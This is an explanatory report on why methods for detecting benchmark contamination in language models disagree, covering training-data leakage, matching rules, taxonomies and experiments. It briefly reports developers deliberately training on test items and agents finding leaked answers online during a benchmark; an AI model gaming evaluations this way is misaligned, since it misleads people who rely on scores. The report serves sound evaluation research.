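# Why methods for detecting benchmark contamination in language models disagree, and why there is no standard tool

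## Benchmarks, training data and the number people want to know

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) estimated that GPT-4's training data contained roughly 21% of DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and 25% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, 2024) later tried several detection methods on the finished model and found no contamination in DROP.

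Both results concern benchmark contamination, which happens when a language model is exposed during training to material from a test later used to grade it, in a form that could raise the grade. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with reference answers, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) called benchmarks "standardized tests" for artificial intelligence, and like school exams, they can leak. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) likens contamination to giving students the problems and solutions before the exam. The students may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students without that access.

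A benchmark item is a question together with its reference answer. In DROP, an item is a passage with a question that takes some counting or arithmetic to answer. In MMLU, which covers dozens of school and professional subjects, it is a multiple-choice question. SWE-bench Verified has 500 items, each built from a real bug report in a public software project. The model receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a change that passes a set of hidden tests. The reference answer is the fix that a human programmer made.

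Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and customers and investors compare them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding et al., 2025) says that a few extra percentage points on a popular benchmark could be worth tens of millions of dollars. The main concern in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos et al., 2023) is that scientists will publish wrong conclusions, and discard correct ones, because the model in their experiment had already been trained on the test.

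### How training works, and where test items get in

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Most of them are set during pre-training, when the developer runs the model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to make the words that actually come next more probable. If that text includes a page of exam answers, the developer trains the model on it in the same way as on a news article.

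Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on curated examples of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training reinforces those that pass an automatic check (such as having the right final answer to a maths problem) or that human raters would prefer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a current version of the whole sequence. NVIDIA started its 120-billion-parameter Super model from a predecessor and trained it to imitate a larger model's predictions (known as distillation) over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Several more rounds of text training followed, then supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The practice tasks included Olympiad-level programming problems, and material like this can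 closely resemble a benchmark.

Test items can enter training data in several ways. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four: web crawlers collect the benchmark's own files from a public repository; they collect blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss the items; fine-tuning collections include questions and answers in the benchmark's style; and some developers add test items on purpose to raise their leaderboard scores. Sainz and colleagues add that, after release, companies retrain their models on what users type, including benchmark questions that researchers paste in. They also warn that distilling a model from a contaminated one raises a separate problem, because the new model's developer may never have handled the test.

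Keeping a benchmark off the web only partly protects it from contamination. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), copies of new benchmarks quickly spread across repositories, forums and derived datasets, and even a benchmark with restricted access can enter training data indirectly, for instance through distillation. The bug reports and fixes in SWE-bench Verified were already public before they were made into a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes answers to a web-research benchmark appearing in academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where a model with a search tool can find them during the test. Looking up an answer this way is not contamination as this report uses the term, because it doesn't happen in training, but a crawler collecting training text for the next model can reach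 the same pages.

For a long time, developers mostly made assumptions about how much benchmark material enters the later stages of training. In 2023 OpenAI judged that GPT-4's post-training data was so small that it was unlikely to contain any particular question, and did not check. NVIDIA compared its post-training data with 30 benchmarks before using it, and removed 20,671 training samples. Although these samples were only about 0.09% of the data, they matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the benchmarks, or 6.0% of all the questions in the 30 benchmarks.

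### Token probabilities and error rates

Most detection methods rely on the probabilities that a language model assigns, at every step, to each token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", for example, the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" a probability of 0.01.

Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text, a number so small that people work with its logarithm instead:

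log p(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

This sum is the log-likelihood. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, their product is 0.09 and the log-likelihood is about −2.4. Dividing by the number of tokens and dropping the minus sign gives the loss, here 0.8. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so an unusually low loss on a benchmark item may mean that the item was in that text. But plain, predictable prose also has a low loss, even when the model wasn't trained on it.

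Whether a hint of this kind amounts to evidence is a question for statistics, and four terms come up again and again.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as striking as the observed one if the model had never been exposed to the benchmark. Suppose a model has to pick the original wording of each of 100 test items from four versions, and it picks correctly 35 times. Guessing would give 25 correct picks on average, and 35 or more a little under 2% of the time, so the p-value is just under 0.02. A large p-value does not show that the model is clean, because the test may have too little power, meaning too small a chance of detecting contamination that is there.

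A false positive is a clean item or benchmark that the method flags as contaminated. A false negative is a contaminated one that it misses. Making a method stricter usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance across all degrees of strictness. It is the probability that a randomly chosen exposed text gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unexposed one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. Some published detectors score close to 50%. In one experiment, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested detectors on a model that had been deliberately contaminated during fine-tuning and then trained further with reinforcement learning. Three of the methods it tried averaged between 47% and 57% across six sets of hard mathematics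 and science questions.

A good AUROC is not enough to make a method usable for auditing a commercial model. Computing AUROC requires knowing which texts the model was exposed to, and an outside auditor does not know this. The auditor needs a cut-off score above which to call a text exposed, and Samuel and colleagues complain that one widely used method does not come with one.

### What an investigator can get at

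The choice of method depends mostly on how much of the model and its data the investigator can reach.

Anyone who has the training text can search it for the benchmark items. This gives an overlap rate, the share of items found in the text under a stated matching rule. OpenAI's 21% and NVIDIA's 6.0% are both overlap rates. Developers can always run this search for their own models, but outsiders can do so only if the developer has published the data, as with the open model BLOOM, whose training text has a public search tool. Sainz and colleagues report that other researchers used this tool and concluded that BLOOM should not be evaluated on XNLI, a benchmark of multilingual inference. Ravaut and colleagues note that the makers of GPT-4 and Claude 3 disclosed nothing about the models' training sets.

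Many developers release a model's parameters but not its training text, as Meta does with its Llama models. Anyone who can run such a model can read its token probabilities and use them in membership tests, which infer from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Most of these tests check whether the model assigns suspiciously high probabilities to benchmark items, or a higher probability to the benchmark in its published order than in a shuffled one.

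Investigators often see only a model's written answers, through a chat window or a paid API. This leaves two families of methods. The first tests the model's memory by asking it to complete a test item from its opening words or to pick the original wording from among paraphrases. The second compares the model's scores on old, public questions with its scores on new or altered ones, on the theory that a contaminated model will do noticeably worse on those.

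These limits determine which results are available to compare. Samuel and colleagues could run all five methods in their study on Llama models but only three on GPT-4 and Claude 3, because the other two need token probabilities. So there was less evidence for the most widely used commercial models of the day, and all of it came from methods that ask the model questions.

### Three quantities under one name

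"How contaminated is it?" can mean three things. The first is the exposed fraction, the share of benchmark items that were in the training data, which researchers estimate by searching the training text. The second is the share of items that left a detectable trace in the finished model, such as a lowered loss or the ability to recite the text. Researchers look for these traces with membership tests and recitation tests. The third is score inflation, the number of points that exposure added to the benchmark score, which researchers try to estimate by comparing results on old and new questions. Score inflation is the number that a customer or scientist reading a leaderboard wants to know.

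A model's exposure to benchmark examples, its memorisation of them and its improvement on them do not always rise and fall together. In *Data Contamination* (2022), Magar and Schwartz compared a model's performance on examples it had and had not been exposed to. They measured separately how well it had memorised the exposed examples and how much better it did the task on them, and found that memorising an example does not guarantee better performance on it.

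Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, show how wide the gap between trace and gain can be. They trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with anything from zero to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. A single copy left a plain trace: in almost all the models, the loss on the test problems fell below the level that, by the researchers' extrapolation, unlimited training on clean text could ever reach. The scores hardly moved. Up to about ten copies the models solved roughly as few problems as the uncontaminated ones, and only at around 100 copies did the scores shoot up. A membership test and a score comparison, both working perfectly, would have disagreed about the model with one copy. (The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, some 350 times fewer than Nemotron 3.5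 Super, so the thresholds of ten and 100 copies should not be carried over to commercial systems.)

The same study also tested the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, back down to the level of clean models. The models and their training data had not changed, so score inflation depends in part on how the examiner runs the test.

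The effect of exposure can also fade with further training. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions into the training text of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters and compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on others they had held back. For a model of 124 million parameters, twelve repetitions of each question raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when training ran to twice the "Chinchilla" ratio, a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. At fifteen times the ratio, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Most recent models are trained well beyond the ratio, which is a reason to think that a few stray copies early in pre-training do little harm. This applies much less to copies seen in post-training, because little training remains in which the model could forget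 them.

Measuring inflation directly requires comparing a model's score with the score of the same model trained without the test items, and no developer trains a frontier model twice to do this. Singh (2026) made the comparison on a small scale in *LeakScale*, using 2,048 new programming tasks with four possible answers each. A private key determines the right answer, so a model cannot work it out from the question. For each combination of two base models and two programming languages, Singh trained one add-on module on the keys to half of the tasks and another on the keys to the rest, so every task had a result with exposure and a result without it. Accuracy without exposure stayed at about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Exposure added between 3.22 and 10.66 points, depending on the model and the language. Singh chose the strength of the add-on modules separately for each combination,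 so the size of the gain partly reflects the set-up, but exposure raised accuracy in all four combinations.

If exposure to one item does not help with the others, score inflation is the exposed fraction multiplied by the average gain on an exposed item. For example, if a quarter of a benchmark's items are in the training text and exposure raises the score on them by an average of 18 points, as it did in the shorter of the two training runs by Bordt and colleagues, the overall score is 4.5 points too high. If the model has since trained on enough new text to forget those items, the exposed fraction is still 25%, but the score is about right.

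## What makes a test item contaminated

Measuring the exposed fraction requires deciding which items count as exposed, and researchers use different criteria. Here is an invented arithmetic item as an example: "A ferry carries 240 passengers a day in summer and a third as many in winter. How many more passengers does it carry on a summer day than on a winter day?" The reference answer is 160.

### Seven ways to have seen one question

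Researchers generally call a test item contaminated if its question and answer appear word for word in the training text. Sainz and colleagues describe training on a benchmark's test set as the worst kind of contamination. The model can then recall the answer without working it out.

A web page might also contain the question without the answer, as in a forum post that nobody replied to. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for exact text search in very large collections, counts this as contamination because it searches only for the question when checking question-and-answer benchmarks. For reading tests, it searches only for the passage. This makes the search simple, but a model cannot recall 160 from a page that doesn't contain it. Other researchers care more about the answers. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes whether the labels (the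 reference answers) leaked as one of the main distinctions in the literature.

Having seen the answer alone would not help a model here, since the number 160 is on millions of pages. It matters more when the answer is a whole sentence. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) examines a model that translates hieroglyphic texts into German. Ancient inscriptions repeat the same formulas, and for 16 of 50 test sentences the exact German translation was in the training data, in some cases as the translation of a different hieroglyphic text. On BLEU, a 0–100 scale of similarity to the reference translation, the model scored 77.9 on those 16 sentences and 39.6 on the 25 clean ones. Some of that gap may exist because stock formulas are easy to translate. Removing the test documents cut the training data by 28.4%, but retraining on the rest only lowered the 77.9 to 73.3, because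 eight of the 16 German sentences remained in other documents.

Opinions start to differ when the training text contains a paraphrase of the test item, such as a question about a boat that takes 240 people daily in July and a third of that number in January. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) counts such rewording as contamination but reports an ongoing debate about it, because it is hard to tell whether a model is recalling the paraphrase or working out the answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* counts paraphrases, translations and discussions derived from an item as contamination.

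Some direct evidence on translations comes from *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (Abbas, Shammaa and Awad, 2026), which fine-tuned four small models on English training questions mixed with Arabic translations of test items, then tested them on the English originals. Every model scored higher on the English MMLU when the mix included all the translated MMLU items than when it included none. Mistral rose from 57.7% to 69.0% and Qwen from 55.3% to 58.1%. Two detection methods that work on the English wording mostly missed the exposure. The comparison models got no other Arabic questions in place of the test items, so some of the gain may come from extra practice. Results were mixed on XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage with each question, and Mistral's score collapsed at full exposure.

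The model may instead have read the document the item was based on, such as an annual report in which the ferry company gives both passenger figures and the difference between them. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) counts this as contamination, because its definition covers any closely related information sufficient to point to the correct answer. A definition this wide has no clear limit, and for a history exam it would include every good history book.

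Researchers disagree most about a different question with the same solution, such as "A bookshop sells 90 books a day in December and a third as many in January. How many more does it sell on a December day?" Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026), in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, treat practice on such questions as harmless. They trained their "contaminated" model on one half of a benchmark and their "uncontaminated" model on the other half, so that the two would differ only in which questions they had seen. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, however, count the bookshop question as a duplicate of the ferry question if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second.

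### Five types, sorted by remedy

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) propose classifying contamination by which remedy fails against it. Their taxonomy separates information that reached the model in training from information that reached it during the test, and divides the training cases by what the information was about.

| Type | What reaches the model | What stops it | The ferry question |
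|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, in any form | Keeping the test private; removing its items from training data | The question, a paraphrase or an Arabic translation |
| Derivative | The material the item was written from | Tracking the sources of items; questions that combine several sources | The company's annual report |
| Temporal | The outcome of an event the item asks about | Asking about events still unresolved at the end of training | Does not arise |
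| Distributional | A pattern shared by many items | Testing on altered or newly generated versions | A mass of "a third as many" questions |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | Isolating the model and reviewing its actions | An answer key that the model finds online |

The usual remedy for each type does not work on the type listed below it. Keeping a test private, which many people regard as the cure for contamination, therefore deals only with direct contamination.

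Angulo and colleagues separate direct from derivative contamination by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. A translation of the ferry question is direct contamination, even if word-matching software misses it, because privacy would have prevented the exposure. The annual report is derivative because it would have been public anyway. Temporal contamination requires a question about the future. If the item, written in May, had asked how many passengers the ferry would carry in August, the figure could have been in the training data of a model trained in October.

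The bookshop question is harder to classify. If a textbook author made it up independently, it is at most part of a distributional problem. If someone produced it by asking a language model to rewrite the ferry question with new names and numbers, keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it, which suggests direct contamination. The wording is the same in both cases, and someone searching the training text usually can't tell where it came from. The repeated German formulas don't fit the taxonomy well either, since they came neither from the test nor from its source documents. Angulo and colleagues wrote their boundary rules after two outside coders disagreed about how to apply the taxonomy, and they have not yet tested the rules.

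They also make contamination depend on what the test claims to measure. Prior access matters only if it lets the model get its score without using the claimed ability. By that standard, the annual report contaminates the ferry question as a test of arithmetic but not as a test of knowledge about ferries.

No method that looks for training data can detect acquired contamination, such as the leaked answers that models find while taking the web-research benchmark BrowseComp. When a better detector flagged 11 unintended solutions in a BrowseComp run by several Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The agents still got five right, and the overall score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that eight of 11 flagged problems stayed correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. So a model that finds a leaked answer may have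 been able to solve the problem without it.

### Rephrased test items

In 2023 the usual check for contamination was a search for n-grams (runs of consecutive words) that appeared in both the test and the training text. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed that a reworded test item could easily go undetected. They had a language model reword each item, and asked for another version if the result still overlapped with the original.

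Yang and colleagues then trained models on the reworded tests. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A CodeLlama model of the same size rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, well above the 67.0% they report for GPT-4. Training on a Chinese translation of the MMLU questions and options produced a score of 80.9%. A search for shared runs of ten words missed every reworded item in the three MMLU subjects they tested.

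Nobody would mistake the 13-billion-parameter Llama for an equal of GPT-4, so the scores plainly overstated its ability. But the dose was extreme. For MMLU the model went through the reworded test 16 times, which is very different from meeting a stray paraphrase once among trillions of other words. (The testing conditions also differed: the original models saw five worked examples before each question and the retrained ones saw none.)

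Yang and colleagues also found rephrased items in ordinary training data, using a language model to judge likely matches. A sample of The Stack, a public collection of code, contained versions of 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems. CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, contained versions of 21, although its makers may not have intended to copy them. Even the official training set of the MATH benchmark overlapped with its test set. For example, one set includes a problem about counting the three-digit multiples of 11, and the other includes a problem about counting the three-digit numbers divisible by 11.

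### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

A semantic duplicate is training text that expresses the content of a test item in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, which is public. They searched 1% of the pre-training text and all of the post-training text, about 260 gigabytes in total.

They first turned every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and used the embeddings to find the training texts closest to each test item. For the two programming benchmarks, they drew candidates from the closest 0.1% in each of five training datasets, taking either the top 100 or a random 100. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

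The results varied widely between benchmarks. Every problem in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems, which come from programming competitions, and easier problems were more likely to have one. The search found none for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that take several steps of reasoning. ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, had few semantic duplicates, but at least 49.5% of its puzzles were in Olmo's reinforcement learning data word for word. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

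Spiesberger and colleagues call their duplicate counts lower bounds because they searched only a sample and their judge missed some real duplicates. But false matches matter too. In their check on unrelated MBPP pairs, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly labeled 4.5% as duplicates. If such errors were independent, 99% of test items would have at least one false match among 100 unrelated candidates (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). The second judge presumably removed many of these. False matches also can't explain most of the MBPP result, since about 90% of its problems had a duplicate as their closest match. The CodeForces result depends more on searching deeply, because the share was only 28.4% when they looked at the closest match alone.

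The definition is a bigger source of disagreement. Of the confirmed pairs, 63.2% of those from CodeForces and 42.9% of those from MBPP were different problems with the same underlying algorithm, like the ferry and the bookshop. Others were more general versions of the test problem. Only about 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs were restatements, paraphrases or translations, including translations between programming languages. Someone who accepts Yang and colleagues' definition but not the wider one would reject roughly seven in ten of the duplicates.

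### What training on duplicates did to the scores

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, paired with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original items from both halves. "Seen" items in the table are those whose duplicates were in the fine-tuning data. The ranges cover several ways of making semantic duplicates, such as retelling a murder mystery with the same clues in a new story.

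| Accuracy (%) | Before | Exact duplicates: seen | Exact duplicates: unseen | Semantic duplicates: seen | Semantic duplicates: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points whether or not it had seen a duplicate of the mystery it was tested on. A comparison between models trained on different halves of the benchmark, like that of Sun and colleagues, would have shown almost no contamination. On MBPP, exact duplicates mostly improved performance on the seen items, which looks more like ordinary memorisation, but semantic duplicates helped on both halves. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones made the model worse. The ZebraLogic results are difficult to interpret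 because the model had already trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles.

These experiments used high concentrations of duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic one. Of the 0.1% of training texts closest to a given MBPP item, about 40% were true duplicates of it, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR by putting four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries into a set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the set, Olmo 3 scored 62.4% on the unseen mysteries, against 51.0% for a version fine-tuned without duplicates. Two Qwen models showed similar gaps of 9.9 and 11.4 points.

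Calling the rate "realistic" needs some qualification, because it comes from very simple programming exercises, which many people will have written independently, and the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The fine-tuning data also included duplicates of all 125 mysteries at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of it. Part of Olmo's gap arose because the clean version got worse after the halfway point, when it had scored 57.4% on the unseen mysteries and the contaminated version had scored 56.5%.

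### Is practice on similar problems cheating?

A pupil who gets the ferry question right after working through fifty "a third as many" questions has learned how to do the sum, not cheated. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, which is that developers may no longer need models that cope with wholly unfamiliar tasks, because they can put every common task into the training data. If the resulting models are useful, it may not matter much that their generalisation is shallow.

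They accept that this objection is valid but give two replies. First, benchmark scores conventionally assume that training and test data are strictly separate, so anyone who abandons that assumption should say so. Second, filling the gaps between familiar examples, even perfectly, may not be the same as handling something really new.

Evidence can only partly settle whether the practice taught a general skill or only the habits of one test, and the results are mixed. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised Olmo's score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like a general gain in programming skill. Training on MuSR did not raise its score on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, but that test may have been too hard to show an improvement, since Olmo was already scoring close to chance (28%, against about 24% for random answers). The comparison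 test for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions, which are a poor measure of skill at logic puzzles.

Spiesberger and colleagues argue that similarity of topic alone does not explain the gains, because training on the closest non-duplicates did not substantially raise scores. For MuSR this is weak evidence, since the closest texts in Olmo's data were not MuSR-like problems. A better control would be to train on new murder mysteries with unrelated plots. If those raised the score just as much, the cause would be practice with the format rather than contact with the test. The quality of the worked solutions also affected the score. In a shorter run on exact duplicates, the model reached 87.1% with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.5% with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. This suggests that the model learned a way of reasoning as well as the answers.

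Angulo and colleagues propose that the evaluator choose a set of harmless alterations before scoring and report results on both the original and altered items. For the ferry question, the evaluator might change 240 to 270 and add a remark about ticket prices. A model that has learned the method should answer the altered question (180) as readily as the original (160). If a model does clearly worse on the altered items, Angulo and colleagues treat the difference as evidence, but not proof, of distributional contamination.

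## Searching the training text for test items

The overlap rate from a search of the training text depends on what counts as a match. A web page may contain a test question without its commas, only half of the question, or just a common phrase from it, so the searcher needs a rule for how much shared text is enough.

Most rules look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A 40-word question contains 33 runs of eight words (words 1 to 8, words 2 to 9, and so on), and a program can look up each run in an index of the training text. A smaller n catches more edited copies but also produces more coincidental matches.

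### Developers' rules from 2019 to 2023

The best-known rules come from developers' papers that are several years old. In 2019, OpenAI reported the percentage of a test set's 8-grams that also appeared in GPT-2's training text, according to Ravaut and colleagues. This percentage covers the whole benchmark and doesn't identify the contaminated items.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports an item-by-item search. OpenAI had tried to remove all test material before training, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The team instead flagged suspect items after training and compared the model's scores with and without them. It flagged any item that shared at least one 13-gram with the training text, or that was shorter than that and appeared there in full. The team accepted false alarms so that it could be confident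 the remaining items were clean.

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, report that OpenAI in fact varied n between 8 and 13 from one benchmark to another. They also describe a much stricter rule that Google used for its PaLM model in 2022, under which an item was contaminated only if more than 70% of its 8-grams were in the training text. (Their own table of earlier practice lists 13 tokens for PaLM instead of 8.)

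For GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI switched from matching words to matching characters. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the team removed all spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character strings from each item, and counted the item as contaminated if any of them appeared in a training document. They searched only for the question or its accompanying passage, not the answer. They warned that small differences in wording could cause the search to miss a real copy, and that ignoring the answers could produce false positives.

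Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) scores each test item by the percentage of its tokens that lie in a run of more than ten tokens shared with the training text. A run may include up to four mismatches, but none in its first ten tokens or at its end. The paper calls items below 20% "clean" and items at 80% or above "dirty".

*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) compared the PaLM and Llama 2 definitions on the same data. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the PaLM definition flagged about 0.04% even with n reduced to 4, while the Llama 2 definition flagged 76.38% with n set to 6. Both used a 70% cut-off. Part of the gap arises because the researchers took PaLM's 70% to apply to sentences in the training documents, not to test items. Short written descriptions of these rules can evidently be interpreted in more than one way.

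### One question under six rules

Here is a longer question about the ferry:

"A ferry carries 240 passengers a day in summer and a third as many in winter. By what percentage, to the nearest whole number, does the number of passengers fall from summer to winter?"

The answer is 67%. The question has 40 words and 200 characters, not counting spaces and punctuation. For simplicity, each word counts as one token. In this example, a tourist website in the training text contains the first sentence (nine words) and an unrelated maths worksheet contains the last one (twelve words), but no document contains the whole question.

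Singh and colleagues distinguish several ways of turning such matches into a score between 0 and 1. With n = 8, three of them give:

Token matching (share of tokens in any shared run): (12 + 9) / 40 = 0.53

N-gram matching (share of 8-grams found): (5 + 2) / 33 = 0.21

Longest match (share of tokens in the longest shared run): 12 / 40 = 0.30

In the second line, the 5 is the number of 8-grams in a run of twelve words, and the 2 is the number in a run of nine.

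Repeating GPT-4's check with new random strings could give a different answer. A 50-character string can start at 151 places in a 200-character text. The worksheet sentence is 60 characters long, so 11 of those strings lie entirely inside it. The website sentence has only 44 characters, so it can't contain any. One random string therefore matches with probability 11/151, or about 7%, and at least one of three matches with probability 1 − (140/151)³ ≈ 0.20.

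*Infini-gram mini* removes the element of chance by testing the 50-character string that starts at each word. It uses Meta's two cut-offs and calls items between them "suspicious". It also keeps spaces and punctuation. For the ferry question, between 15% and 21% of the strings match, depending on whether the full stops and the spaces after them match, so the item can fall on either side of the 20% cut-off.

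| Rule | Score for the ferry question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, with n = 13 | No shared run of 13 words | Clean |
| GPT-3, with n = 8 | Two shared runs | Contaminated |
| PaLM | 0.21 (cut-off 0.70) | Clean |
| GPT-4 | One chance in five of a match | Usually clean |
| Llama 2 | 0.30 | Neither clean nor dirty |
| *Infini-gram mini* | 0.15 to 0.21 | Clean or suspicious |

For this question "clean" is the better answer, because a model could not have learned 67% from either document. But the rules that give this answer can miss a copied question. Suppose another website copies the entire question but changes "numbers" to "figures", "reduction" to "decline" and "whole" to "full". These are words 13, 26 and 39, so the longest unchanged run is twelve words and a 13-gram search finds no match. N-gram matching gives 15/33, or 0.45, which is still clean under PaLM's cut-off. The longest match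 is 12/40, the same score as for the harmless worksheet. Token matching does better, with 0.90, and so does Meta's rule, because its allowance for mismatches lets the match continue through all three changed words.

### Stock phrases and shared sources

The worksheet sentence is a stock phrase, and stock phrases often cause false positives. Singh and colleagues give examples from mathematical word problems, including "a mosaic with chips of" and "to make every square inch of the". A question made up of several common phrases can get a high score even though its matches come from unrelated pages, so the researchers proposed counting only the longest match.

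False positives also occur when a benchmark's passages come from existing texts. OpenAI's GPT-3 rule flagged more than 90% of the items in DROP and two other reading tests. The researchers checked some of the matches by hand, and in every one the training data contained the passage but not the question and answer. The model may have picked up background information, but it could not have memorised the answers.

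OpenAI's figure for DROP in GPT-4's training data was only 21%. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had different training data, but the difference in matching rules alone could produce a large gap. If a 1,000-character passage shares one 13-word quotation, 65 characters long, with a web page, the GPT-3 rule always flags it. The GPT-4 rule flags it only if at least one of three random strings falls inside the quotation, which has about a 5% chance of happening. Many of the GPT-4 matches may also be passages without their questions, since OpenAI searched for passages as well as questions.

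The rule also flagged 25% of a German-to-English translation test for GPT-3, but inspection showed that none of the flagged examples appeared in the training data as translated pairs. Most of the matches were news snippets in one language. In a word-reversal puzzle, many of the flagged items were palindromes, such as "kayak = kayak". Some flagged items were real copies, though. The training data contained 132 problems from the Winograd test of what pronouns refer to, in a different format from the one OpenAI used in testing.

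OpenAI found that a quarter of its benchmarks had overlap rates above 50%, yet removing the flagged items usually barely changed the score. It concluded that either the method had greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect. Comparing scores could not show which explanation was right, and only the manual checks gave some evidence that the method had overestimated contamination.

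### Judging a rule by its effect on scores

Singh and colleagues tried to make the choice of rule less arbitrary. They argued that a good rule should flag the items on which a model has an unfair advantage, and they judged rules by a quantity called the estimated performance gain:

estimated gain = score on all items − score on clean items

The estimated gain equals the flagged share of items multiplied by the difference between the scores on flagged and clean items. If a rule flags half of a benchmark, and the model solves 60% of the flagged items and 40% of the clean ones, the overall score is 50% and the estimated gain is 10 points. If exposure is the only difference between the two groups, the estimated gain equals score inflation.

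Singh and colleagues compared four ways of scoring the matches: the three in the worked example and a version of Meta's rule that they call token extension. They applied these to 13 benchmarks and seven models, four from Meta's first Llama series (7 to 65 billion parameters) and three from the open Pythia series (1.4 to 12 billion). The two series were trained on different texts, and the researchers had access to both.

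A score between 0 and 1 needs a cut-off. For each model-benchmark pair, they chose the cut-off at which the estimated gain was largest relative to its margin of error. They call the whole procedure the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM). The table shows how many of the seven models had a statistically significant gain under each scoring method. The last column gives the cut-off chosen for the largest Llama model, using the scoring method that worked best on that benchmark.

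| Benchmark | N-gram matching | Token matching | Token extension | Longest match | Cut-off, Llama 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Hard | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.05 |
| HellaSwag | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.24 |
| PIQA | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.13 |
| TriviaQA | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0.18 |
| HumanEval | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.10 |
| MMLU | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 0.08 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.11 |
| MBPP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.08 |
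| MATH | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.22 |
| Natural Questions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Total | 37 | 36 | 33 | 54 | |

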